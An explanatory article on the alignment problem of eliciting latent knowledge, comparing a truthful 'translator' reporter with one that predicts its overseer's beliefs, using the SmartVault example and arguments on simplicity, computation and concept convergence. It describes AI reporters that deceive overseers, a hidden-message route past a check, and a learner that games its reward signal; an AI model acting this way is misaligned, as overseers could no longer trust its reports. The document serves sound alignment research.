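# Whether it is simpler and cheaper for an AI to report the truth or to predict its overseer's beliefs

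## Two ways for a model to answer a question, and what each costs

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. During training, a machine-learning model can learn facts that its trainers do not know. ELK researchers look for training methods that would make the model report those facts, even when nobody can check the report.

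The training labels come from an overseer, which may be a person, a team or a weaker model, and they record what the overseer believes. A model can match them equally well by reporting what it knows or by predicting what the overseer would say. The two policies differ only on questions the overseer would get wrong, and those are the questions where people most need the model's help. If both policies fit the training data, training may produce whichever is simpler to specify or takes less computation to run. Researchers disagree about which policy that is. Some think it is reporting the truth, some think it is predicting the overseer, and some think it depends on the model's size.

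### The SmartVault

The standard illustration of the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. It describes the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. The building has a camera, many other sensors, and actuators that combine in too many ways for the owner to operate by hand, so the owner leaves the controls to an AI system.

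The core of that system is a predictor. Given the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, it predicts the footage the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for the action sequence with the best predicted rating.

People can follow some of these action sequences from start to finish, but many are far too complicated. A complicated one might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the footage would still get a high rating. More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them, partly because a capable enough planner might defeat them all, and partly because an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

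The predictor, however, predicts the footage correctly. To forecast that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a robber has tampered with the camera, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The owner could therefore attach a reporter, an extra part of the model that uses this internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The owner trains the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious on screen, and hopes that it will also answer truthfully in cases that no person can follow.

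### Translating and simulating

Whether they carry over depends on what the reporter has learned to compute. To make that precise, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the overseer each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables linked by probabilities. Reasoning with a Bayes net means fixing the observed variables and working out how probable each value of the others is, given those observations. This is called inference, and it can be very hard because it amounts to finding the best explanations for the observations.

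The two nets may contain different variables. The overseer's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have no such variable, and instead have one for every point in space, recording what is there. Researchers call such a difference in concepts an ontology mismatch.

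A direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's picture into the overseer's terms:

1. The predictor does inference in its own net and arrives at a distribution over all its variables.
2. For each of the overseer's variables that bears on the question, the reporter applies a function to some of the predictor's variables. For the diamond's location, it goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, and checks which of the overseer's options covers that point.
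3. The reporter reads the answer off the overseer's variables, as the overseer would.

An overseer simulator, which the literature usually calls the human simulator, takes much less from the predictor:

1. The reporter copies only the observable items: the first part of the video, the action sequence, and the predicted second part of the video.
2. It does inference in the overseer's net from those items alone.
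3. It reads the answer off the same variables that the translator would use.

In ARC's phrasing, the translator fills in what the human should believe and the simulator fills in what the human would believe.

Paul Christiano, the first of the report's authors, had written the two rules as formulas earlier in 2021. Let *s* stand for a possible history of the world as the overseer conceives of it, P for the overseer's probabilities over such histories, and O(*s*) for what the sensors would show if *s* happened. Answer(*q*, …) takes a question *q* and a distribution over histories and returns the answer. An idealized human who sees the observation ω then gives

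Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω)).

The simulator computes the same thing. The translator starts from the predictor's own histories *s*′, with its probabilities P′ and its own account O′ of what the sensors would show, and uses a map *c* that turns each of the predictor's histories into one of the overseer's:

Answer(*q*, *c*(P′(*s*′ | O′(*s*′) = ω))).

The two rules can give opposite answers, as in this example with invented numbers. Before seeing the footage, the overseer assigns a 90 percent probability to the diamond staying put, 9.9 percent to a theft in plain view and 0.1 percent to a theft hidden by faked footage. The footage shows a diamond, which rules out a theft in plain view and leaves the overseer 99.9 percent sure that the diamond is safe. The predictor has computed that the action sequence leads to an attack on the camera, so it assigns 98 percent to the hidden theft and 2 percent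 to the diamond staying put, and the footage changes neither figure. Asked whether the diamond is in the room, the simulator answers yes and the translator answers no.

Much here depends on the map *c*, and nobody has a general definition of it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot state precisely what the translating functions should do or why they should exist. They rely on cases where the right translation is obvious, such as when a diamond has clearly left the room.

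*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a commentary on the ARC report, distinguishes the two reporters by their structure. One looks up answers in the predictor, while the other reasons for itself from the footage. The word "simulator" can also mislead by suggesting that the reporter is trying to please people. On the commentary's reading, the overseer simulator is one member of a wider class, since a reporter could reason from the footage in a way that resembles no human and still answer every training question correctly. Like the overseer simulator, it would fail on hard questions because it never consults the predictor, which holds the knowledge needed to answer them.

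### Why the training loss cannot choose

The training set contains only situations that the overseer understood. In those situations the overseer's belief is correct, a good predictor represents the same facts, and both reporters give the answer on the label. They therefore have the same training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates how the reporters differ with two worlds that produce identical footage. In the first, the diamond is on its pedestal, and both reporters answer that it is there. In the second, the diamond is gone and the camera has been hacked, and only the translator's answer changes. A correct label from the second world would give the reporters different losses, but the overseer cannot supply one.

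If the two reporters fit the training data equally well, which one training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to favor some solutions over others. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss, and it is not obvious which reporter those steps would reach. Developers can also add a bias deliberately with a regularizer, a penalty that favors solutions with some chosen property. Training then minimizes the loss plus the penalty, so it favors the reporter with the lower penalty when both have the same loss.

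A label that records an overseer's mistake favors the simulator, because only the simulator reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues set such errors aside, arguing that a training process that really favored the translator would still produce it despite a few of them. The arguments below about simplicity and computation also assume that the labels are correct.

### From inaccessible information to the ARC report

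Christiano raised this question in 2020, before the SmartVault example, when he described "inaccessible information", meaning facts that a model uses but that no one can check or reliably train it to state. For example, a model that predicts what Alice will say next may represent what she is thinking, but its training gives it no reason to put those thoughts into words. Christiano worried that a model given a question it could not answer directly might instead work out which answer its trainer would like best. He suspected that this policy could be simpler than an honest one, because it needs only a description of the substitution, whereas an honest policy needs new machinery for turning internal states into language.

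That version assumed a model that already understood people well. In 2021 Christiano went on to consider a case without this assumption. In that case, a reporter builds its own model of the overseer from scratch, and it may still be simpler than the translator because the map *c* could be very complicated. The December report kept this later version and treated it as the more general threat, since it applies to a predictor in any domain, including one that never had to model a human.

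ARC credited researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group, with an interest in the problem long before its own, and pointed to Eliezer Yudkowsky's discussion of essentially the same bad reporter. Yudkowsky put more weight on errors in the labels, whereas ARC put more on inductive bias, which is why it became central to compare how simple each way of answering is and how much computation it takes.

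### Several meanings of "cheap"

Arguments about which reporter is cheaper often slide between quantities that can move in opposite directions.

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a program or model. Running time is the amount of computation a reporter performs to answer a question. A program with a shorter description can take longer to run. For example, suppose two programs each return the *n*th prime number for any *n* up to a million. The first tests each whole number in turn and counts the primes. It fits in a few lines, but to find the millionth prime it has to test every number up to 15,485,863. The second stores all million primes in a table of about three megabytes and answers with a single lookup. A simplicity prior gives more weight to the first program because it is shorter to describe, while a speed prior gives more weight to the second because it runs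 faster.

Parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model, is a different thing from description length. If the same few values recur in a pattern, a huge model can have a short description. Christiano and colleagues lean on this possibility in one of their arguments. They imagine a predictor that works at the level of atoms: it has an enormous number of variables, but every atom obeys the same laws, so the laws need stating only once. (The starting positions are another matter, and the authors concede that those would take many bits.)

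Circuit size is the number of elementary operations in a computation laid out as fixed wiring, with no loops. If a program states a loop once, the circuit has to repeat the loop's steps for every pass. The table of primes is large by this measure too, because its circuit needs wiring for all million entries even though each question uses only one. A neural network is like a circuit in that each layer acts once on a given input, but a language model that writes a word at a time runs the same layers again for every word, as a loop would.

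The last difficulty is finding a solution in training, since even a short and fast solution can be nearly impossible to find. A ten-digit lock code takes 34 bits to write down and a few seconds to enter, but someone without it may need ten billion attempts. Gradient descent does better than blind guessing when partial progress lowers the loss. A reporter that becomes useful only when every piece is in place doesn't provide that advantage, however short and fast it would be once built.

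The penalties that developers can apply are proxies for these quantities. In ARC's pseudocode, the complexity penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, and the speed penalty is the time the reporter takes to answer. A sum of squares depends on how large the parameters are, not on how many bits are needed to describe them, so this penalty would not necessarily select the reporter with the shorter description.

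A simulator has to contain the overseer's whole model of the world and do inference in it, even to answer one simple question. A translator has to contain only the rules that connect the predictor's variables to the overseer's concepts, and it can reuse inference the predictor has already done. But those rules may become longer and take more time to apply as the predictor grows, while the overseer's model stays the same size.

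### One plausible counterexample

Christiano and colleagues tested their ideas in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker responds with a test case that describes how the predictor and the overseer might work. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can then ask for details and try to show that the breaker's scenario is inconsistent. If the scenario holds up, the strategy fails and the builder must find another. In the first round, which uses the SmartVault example, the builder proposes training on easy questions, and the breaker proposes a case in which the predictor and the overseer use different Bayes nets. The strategy fails because training might produce a reporter that simulates the overseer.

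The breaker has to meet a fairly demanding standard. The model must understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and in some sense know better. ARC does not formally define knowing, but the clearest sign of it is that the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while answering that the event did not happen.

The breaker only has to show that the story is plausible, not that it is likely. In *My research methodology*, Christiano counts a failure story as plausible if it contradicts nothing he knows about the real world. One story failed that test because its AI predicted everything by simulating atoms, and the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. Christiano repaired the story by having the predictor reason at a coarser level, though still in terms unfamiliar to people, and the difficulty came back.

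*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people often conflate several distinct reasons for assuming the worst. ARC gives at least two. The first is that a method that works on human-level AI might break soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to devise another. The second is that a researcher can think through many toy cases in the time it takes to run one experiment. This second reason would be a good one even for someone who expected real models to behave well.

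Christiano accepts that no trained network does tidy inference in a Bayes net, but he doubts that this matters much. He expects capable models to contain steps that resemble logical deduction and probabilistic updating, among much else, and he knows of no alignment method that works because a model is messy. This seems a good reason to distrust a method that fails on the simple case, but it is a much weaker guide to what a particular model will do. The ARC report allows for this in what it calls a caricature, where a method that breaks down on tidy predictors at a billion parameters might work on messy real ones until they reach a trillion. A case in which the simulator takes less computation shows that such a model could exist. The game was not designed to settle how often training would produce one, or at what size, which are empirical questions.

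The counterexamples are not all equally strong. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new strategies and received 197 proposals. It awarded $5,000 to $20,000 to each of the 32 that got past every counterexample on its list at the time. ARC had counterexamples to these too, but some required what it called a further pessimistic assumption about the world. For example, one proposal rewarded a reporter for giving answers that were useful to a second AI. The counterexample to the more careful versions assumed that a bad reporter could efficiently hide a message in its choice among the many possible worlds that fit the footage, and ARC was not sure that there is a tractable way to do this.

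## The case that reporting the truth is cheaper

Correct labels alone cannot guarantee a truthful reporter. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a formal version of ELK, in which a causal graph represents the environment and the developers observe only some of its variables. If feedback depends only on the agent's behavior, any training strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluation, even if every evaluation during training was correct. Training could still strongly tend to produce truthful reporters, and people who expect this usually argue that truthful reporters need less computation.

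In 2021, after seven years of conversations about alignment with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find some way to get sufficiently smart models to report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the loss function. He thought it especially worth looking for cases where this would fail, because it was part of the "consensus" optimism. Many alignment researchers seemed to him very skeptical of the whole project.

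Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that reporting the truth would be easier for an AI than predicting its overseer's beliefs. The predictor has to understand the situation anyway, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that understanding into human language. Several arguments support this view, and they rest on different assumptions.

### Looking up the answer

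The look-up argument compares description lengths. Both reporters need some machinery for reading a question and wording a reply, so those costs cancel. That leaves the translator's functions on one side, and on the other the simulator's copy of the overseer's model with the means to use it. Writing |*x*| for the number of bits needed to specify *x*, the translator is shorter when

Σ |*f*<sub>c</sub>| < |*M*| + |*I*| + |*E*|,

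where *f*<sub>c</sub> is the function for concept *c*, *M* is the overseer's model, *I* is the inference procedure and *E* extracts the observations. The sum runs over the concepts that the questions involve.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the overseer has 10,000 concepts and specifying how each one depends on the others takes 500 bits. The model then takes 5 million bits. Suppose inference and extraction add another 150,000. If the questions cover all 10,000 concepts, the translator is shorter as long as its functions average fewer than 515 bits each.

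That margin is thin, but the narrow-question argument widens it. Developers could train a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. If the question involves five concepts, the translator needs five functions, and it stays shorter than the simulator unless those functions average more than a million bits each. The simulator barely shrinks, because it may need anything the overseer knows about cameras, lighting, locks or thieves to work out what the overseer would conclude from the footage.

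The look-up argument depends on the functions being short compared with the overseer's model. Christiano and colleagues accept that this could be true when the predictor's own net is fairly small, but dispute it for very large nets. The narrow-question argument can work with much longer functions, but only if nothing much smaller than the overseer's model would reproduce the overseer's answers to the one question. This seems doubtful if the training cases are easy. A rule that answers yes whenever the footage shows a diamond and none of a few glaring signs of tampering might match every label and still miss hidden tampering. Narrowing the question makes rules like this shorter too, so the training set would have to include enough varied cases to rule them out.

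### The extra step

Another argument is based on the order in which a model computes things. To predict footage of a robbery, the predictor first computes what the robber does and then what the camera will show. A translator can answer once the robber's actions have been computed, but a simulator also needs the predicted footage, and must then work out what the overseer would infer from it.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robber who steals the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera. The screen later rips. The translator can report the theft once the predictor has computed it, but the simulator must wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip before the video ends, because that determines whether a person watching would notice. People similarly argue that lying takes humans more effort than telling the truth, and that training models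 to confess could work because an honest confession is easier to produce than a cover story.

The argument assumes that the predictor computes events before it computes how they look on camera, and that a reporter can read the events at that point. A predictor that had learned direct shortcuts from actions to pixels might never compute what happened in the room, though it would then be less clear that it had knowledge of those events. The simulator has to wait for the footage, but the predictor must produce the footage anyway, so this adds nothing to the system's total computation. The simulator's extra computation is the backward reasoning from the footage, which the translator may avoid by reusing the predictor's inference.

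### Concepts in common

If the predictor already has a variable for the diamond's location, the translator's function for that concept is little more than a pointer to it. According to the shared-concepts argument, this will usually be the case, at least for models trained on human text. People write in terms of diamonds, rooms and thefts, so representing those things should help a model predict their writing.

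A more general version of the argument does not depend on text. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes an abstraction as a summary of the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. Such summaries are often small compared with everything going on in that part. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same ones.

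Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. Let the overseer and the predictor assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. Each explains the connection between them with a hidden variable, or latent, of its own. Two conditions matter:

- **Mediation:** given the latent, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent, so the latent accounts for everything that connects them.
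- **Redundancy:** *X*<sub>1</sub> alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is *X*<sub>2</sub> alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk provide no further information about the other.

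Suppose both agents' latents satisfy mediation. By the theorem, the overseer's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of the predictor's, whatever latent the predictor uses, if and only if the overseer's latent is natural. If it is natural, it can be recovered from *X*<sub>1</sub> alone and also from *X*<sub>2</sub> alone, so it consists of information the two share, and the predictor's latent must contain all such information. Conversely, the predictor could use either *X*<sub>1</sub> or *X*<sub>2</sub> as its latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. The guarantee must cover both choices, so the overseer's latent must be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

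The result also tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. The two batches nearly always have the same majority side, and seeing one leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

This gives a reason for translating functions to exist, which the ARC report lacked, but it doesn't limit their length. If the predictor's latent were the raw footage, the function for "diamond" would have to recognize diamonds from pixels. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited internal bandwidth to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates. That would make translation short, but it is not a theorem. The two agents must also agree about the relevant observables, but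 a predictor is most useful where it predicts things that the overseer does not.

Critics doubt that there is one natural set of concepts to converge on. *Abstractions are not Natural* imagines two systems with the same goals, one with a color camera and the other with a black-and-white camera. Only the first develops a concept of blue. If the camera explains the difference, then concepts depend on what a system observes, and the SmartVault's predictor has many sensors that people lack. The essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* describes a "pervasive optimism" in AI safety and interpretability about natural structure, and grants that alignment would be much more tractable if the optimism were justified. Even temperature may be less natural than it looks, because deriving thermodynamics from the motion of particles involves choosing which details to ignore, and different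 observers could choose differently. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem likewise assumes that agents already agree on how to divide the world into parts.

### Do different models converge?

Most of the recent evidence concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text.

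A common test compares a vision model with a language model on about a thousand captioned images. For each image, researchers find the ten other images that the vision model represents most similarly. They then find the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to that image's caption. The score is the average fraction of the ten images whose captions are also among the ten captions. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

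Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, but part of that trend came from how similarity was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wider networks get higher scores on some similarity measures even when the representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the image-caption pairs and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbors.

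*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbors. The researchers linked all the samples in each representation into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects every point, and counted the links that two trees had in common. More capable models shared more links, even after correction, which suggests that models increasingly agree on which samples are related. They agreed much less on how far apart the samples are.

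Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) make a more damaging criticism in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With only a thousand samples, the nearest neighbor of a car may be any other vehicle, so models can agree because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million samples, the agreement score for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Agreement held steady only when the number of neighbors grew with the collection. They concluded that the models share broad categories but arrange things differently within them.

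They also found that the trend leveled off for newer language models. The latest work, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026), partly reverses that finding. It tested 21 generative language models and found only a weak to moderate trend on short, noisy captions, but a clearer one on careful human descriptions, where the correlation with general knowledge was 0.66. The neighbor score between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Roughly 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, out of the thousands that the language models use. Herbst and colleagues also cite earlier work that joined separately trained vision and language models with lightweight added layers and limited paired data. This may be the most encouraging result about how hard translation is, because it shows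 that a short map can be useful.

Still, models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models to list what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", and sorted the answers into types, such as emotions, social situations and word associations. No model's pattern correlated with the human one above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate above 0.9. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better. When the researchers instead asked the models to rate words on named dimensions, such as emotion or color, the best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better.

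The experiment does not distinguish between two explanations for that contrast. The models may contain the human concepts but not use them by default, in which case a translator could find them easily. Or they may be good at predicting how people would rate words, which is what a simulator does.

Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found that concepts align closely across Qwen language models of different sizes but only weakly across model families. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 75 models with people on judgments of similarity between concepts, and no existing benchmark fully accounted for how human-like a model was. General ability is therefore an imperfect guide to how short a translation would be. There is less evidence about systems that forecast the effects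 of actions, as the SmartVault's predictor does. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that convergence in such models remains largely unexplored.

On balance, the evidence suggests that AIs and humans share broad categories, which might be enough to tell whether a diamond has left the room. It gives less reason to expect a short translation from an AI's concepts to human concepts for fine distinctions, such as between a diamond and an excellent fake.

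### When the predictor already models the overseer

So far the simulator has had to build its model of the overseer from scratch. A predictor trained on human text, or one that must forecast what the vault's owner will do next, may already contain such a model. The post *a problem and three ideas* considers a single model that learns both the real answer and the answer a human would give. The computations for the two answers share almost everything, because most of the work is predicting what happens in the world, and they differ only in the step that extracts an answer.

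The look-up argument fails in that case because the overseer's model, the inference procedure and the extraction of observations are already in place. The simulator only has to specify where the predictor stores the overseer's conclusion. The narrow-question argument fails for the same reason, since a pointer to one predicted belief can be as short as a pointer to one fact.

The extra-step argument depends on when the predictor runs its model of the overseer. If the predictor works out the overseer's belief for every input anyway, the simulator has no backward reasoning left to do. If the predictor runs that model only when a task calls for it, the simulator needs extra computation to run it, although this adds almost nothing to the length of the simulator's description.

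Shared concepts still keep the translation short, but a short translation no longer guarantees that the translator has the advantage. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, has argued that it should take few bits to distinguish the truth from what people believe inside a given model. In principle, a list of correct answers to questions that people cannot answer would be enough. If a million candidate readings of a model's internal state all fit the training labels, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers could narrow them to one. The argument doesn't require anyone to have the list, because it only shows that a short specification exists. But specifying the overseer's belief could take just as few bits, and a short specification may still be very hard for training to find.

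A model trained on human text also learns human concepts as people apply them in practice. To predict when people will call something a tree, it needs the rule they use, which would count a convincing enough plastic tree as a tree. It has much less need to represent what they would call a tree after studying the object properly. The text-trained models most likely to share the overseer's concepts are therefore also the most likely to already contain a model of the overseer, including the overseer's mistakes.

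## The case that predicting the overseer is cheaper

In 2021 Christiano argued that when a predictor already models the overseer, a reporter that simulates the overseer can be shorter than one that reports the truth. His example is a system that watches video from the last few days and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People who know what happened next write the answers for the training set, and a good enough predictor can predict those answers too.

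### Pointing to the label

The simulator needs only a rule for finding the part of the predictor that predicts what goes into the training set. The translator needs rules for putting the predictor's internal states into words, and much of what words mean can't be derived from any shorter description. For example, no law of nature explains why a stool is not quite a chair. The predictor must already represent such facts in some form, because it predicts people who talk about chairs. The simulator reuses that model of people, including how they use language, while the translator has to specify language a second time.

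In Christiano's illustrative figures, the predictor takes a trillion bits to specify, the simulator's rule takes 1,000 and the translator's rules take 10,000. Both programs include the predictor, so the simulator is shorter by 9,000 bits. A simplicity prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit, so it favors the simulator by a factor of 2<sup>9,000</sup>, even though 9,000 bits is less than a hundred-millionth of either program's length.

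The figures are invented, but some arithmetic suggests that they are not biased against the translator. In a predictor with a trillion places to look, the address of one place takes about 40 bits, so 1,000 bits is enough for 25 addresses. If the translator had to cover 10,000 concepts, and the predictor had a ready-made variable for each, the addresses alone would take 400,000 bits. The simulator needs only one pointer to answer questions about anything the overseer has a view on.

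Better labels do not obviously help. Developers could use extra footage, several people and AI assistance to label questions that a person gets wrong at first glance. That would rule out a reporter that predicts a person's first answer. But a reporter could instead predict the answer this more careful process would give. Christiano puts a pointer to that process at 2,000 bits, 8,000 fewer than the translator needs.

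The factor of 2<sup>9,000</sup> applies to an idealized learner that weights whole programs by their length. It is unclear how a gap of 9,000 bits would affect gradient descent. Something like the pointer argument probably still applies, since training should more easily produce a reporter that uses the trained predictor's existing features than one that builds new ones. This favors the simulator only if the overseer's answer is easier to find in the predictor than the fact itself.

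### Matching the overseer's wording

So far the two reporters fit the training data equally well, but they may not if they must answer in free text. A commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano's 2021 post restating the problem, pointed out that a correct answer can usually take many forms and that the model has to pick the one the person would use. Doing that well probably takes a fairly good understanding of how the person thinks.

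The loss from not knowing how the overseer will phrase an answer can add up quickly. Suppose there are eight equally good ways to say that the diamond is on its pedestal, and a model of the overseer would reveal which one the overseer will choose. A reporter without that model can only give each phrasing equal probability, so it loses three bits per answer under the usual loss for text. After 3,000 answers it has lost 9,000 bits, as much as the whole gap in Christiano's example. A truthful reporter could avoid this loss by translating the content and taking only the phrasing from the predictor's model of the overseer. It would then need both the translation rules and the pointer to that model, which take 11,000 bits together, compared with 1,000 for the pointer alone.

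Christiano agreed that training would have to do something clever to make the truthful policy even plausibly optimal. He suggested not asking the model to imitate people's answers. In the version he and his colleagues describe, the trainer generates a second answer for comparison and gives the first a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse, and 0 otherwise. All eight phrasings then score the same. The rule is awkward for probabilities, because if the diamond stays in place, an answer of 10 percent is not unambiguously worse than one of 90 percent. They would avoid this problem by asking about one sampled outcome at a time and estimating the probability from many samples.

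This seems to solve most of the wording problem, which never arose for yes-or-no questions. But the pointer is just as short as before.

### Looking at the finger

Yudkowsky's version of the argument depends mainly on accuracy. In his example, one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and a second person presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. The button press is the label, and it comes at the end of a causal chain that starts with a strawberry growing on a farm and continues until the second person sees it on the pedestal and decides that it is a strawberry. The trainers mean to pick out the strawberry, but they can do so only through the second person's judgment and button press. Yudkowsky compares this to pointing at something and having the learner look at the finger.

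A concept from late in the chain will tend to fit the labels better than one from early in it. The concept "whatever makes the button go down" includes strawberries, to the extent that they cause people to press it, but also everything else that affects the button. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. A model of the control room that includes the peel can account for that label, but no fact about strawberries can. A sufficiently capable learner looking only for accuracy would end up with a concept that could be satisfied by a plastic strawberry that fooled the second person, or by a small robot that ran over and pressed the button. Experiments would not correct the error, because the AI would make the plastic strawberry, see the button go down, and count that as confirmation.

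This argument could succeed even if the translator were shorter. The difference in description length is a fixed number of bits, but the simulator's advantage grows with every mistake it predicts. Suppose the translator is 9,000 bits shorter and the overseer errs once in every thousand labels. Even if the translator allows for that error rate, it loses about ten bits on each mistake, so the simulator makes up the difference after roughly 900 mistakes, or 900,000 labels.

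Mistakes in the labels favor the simulator only if the model can predict them. In Christiano's example, a person glances around a room, counts the chairs and misses a hidden one, as do people who later check the video. The wrong count favors the simulator only if the model has information about the chair and about why everyone overlooked it. Otherwise the simulator cannot predict the error any better than the translator can. Christiano therefore aimed for labels with no mistakes that the model could identify, which is a less demanding standard than perfect labels. It may still be hard to meet, because people most want to question systems that detect what people miss.

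Yudkowsky thought the problem might be solvable. For instance, an algorithm might keep everything it learns about the second person in one part of its causal model, separate from the strawberry. But he worried that the separation would be incomplete, because the learned concept of a strawberry could include very detailed properties of the object that matter only because they affect what the second person will believe. The AI would then have a model of that person again, inside its concept of a strawberry.

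### How much language the predictor supplies

The pointer argument assumes that a translator gets little help from the predictor's knowledge of language. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the problem with Christiano, examined that assumption in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He compared two models that share a predictor *W* and a procedure for deducing further statements from what *W* represents. They differ only in the last step:

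- The translator, *f*<sub>+</sub>, turns the question into a statement in the model's internal language, finds the answer among the deductions, and turns that answer into words.
- The simulator, *f*<sub>−</sub>, treats the question as a string of characters and searches for a deduction about what a human would reply to that string. It never has to understand the question.

Taken alone, *f*<sub>−</sub> is much shorter, because it contains nothing about what words mean. But both models already include *W*, so the fair comparison is between the bits each step needs once *W* is available. The translator is no longer than the simulator if

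|*f*<sub>+</sub> given *W*| ≤ |*f*<sub>−</sub> given *W*|.

Hubinger thought this very plausible, at least as a tie. A predictor that includes people should contain a great deal of information about their language, which the translator could also use. In Christiano's example, sharing this information would have to reduce the translator from 10,000 bits to 1,000 just to remove its disadvantage, and something else would still have to favor it. Christiano's own remedy was a prior that fills in the predictor in two stages, and he expected that, too, to do no more than remove the disadvantage.

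Hubinger also described two cases in which the gap remains. In one, the predictor models people as collections of neurons. It correctly predicts what they will say, but their knowledge of language is spread across the simulated cells and is hard to read off. This hardly affects the simulator, because its output is still words, but the translator would have to specify the meanings of those words from scratch. Literally simulating brains would take an impractical amount of compute, so this case matters mostly as the extreme end of a range. Any model that predicts speech would have the problem to some degree if its representations of word meanings were hard to separate from everything else.

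In the other case, the predictor does represent people as reasoning in language, including their mistakes. Suppose it represents the vault's owner as following the rule that if the camera shows the diamond and the alarm is silent, the diamond is in the room. A translator that learns what "the diamond is in the room" means by copying this rule will answer yes when someone has hacked the camera and disabled the alarm, just as the simulator would.

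To avoid this, the translator has to separate what people mean from what they get wrong. It cannot throw out everything peculiar to people, because what they mean by their words is also peculiar to them. A guard who says that no one entered the data center may mean that no one entered without a pass, and the translator should keep that convention. But if a thief has altered the entry logs, the translator should drop the guard's belief that they are complete. The instructions for telling conventions from mistakes add to the translator's length, and nobody has a good estimate of how much.

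This second case looks more serious for models trained on human text, because they learn human mistakes along with human concepts. To study possible remedies, Hubinger then assumed, without proof, that a simplicity prior alone would not be enough to make a model report the truth.

### A simulator with its own model of people

By December 2021 ARC had stopped using the pointer argument as its main counterexample. Christiano and colleagues still thought a reporter would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people if the two were trained together. They set the argument aside because preventing this reuse would not solve the problem. If developers hid information about humans from the predictor, for example, the simulator would have no existing model of people to reuse, but the reporter could still build its own model of the overseer, and that model might still be shorter than the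 translator.

A remedy for a simulator that builds its own model has to rely on something other than simplicity. Such a remedy would probably also work against a simulator that borrows its model, because the two behave alike in most other respects. ARC therefore treated the self-built version as both the harder and the more general problem.

The self-built version is not necessarily the likelier outcome of training, because building a model of a person takes far more bits than pointing to an existing one. In the invented example for the look-up argument, a self-built simulator took 5.15 million bits, compared with Christiano's figure of 1,000 for a pointer. A translator of a million bits would be much simpler than that simulator but far more complex than the pointer. ARC's choice makes sense for someone looking for a method that never fails, but the pointer seems the more relevant competitor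 for someone guessing what a present-day language model will learn, because the language model already contains a model of people.

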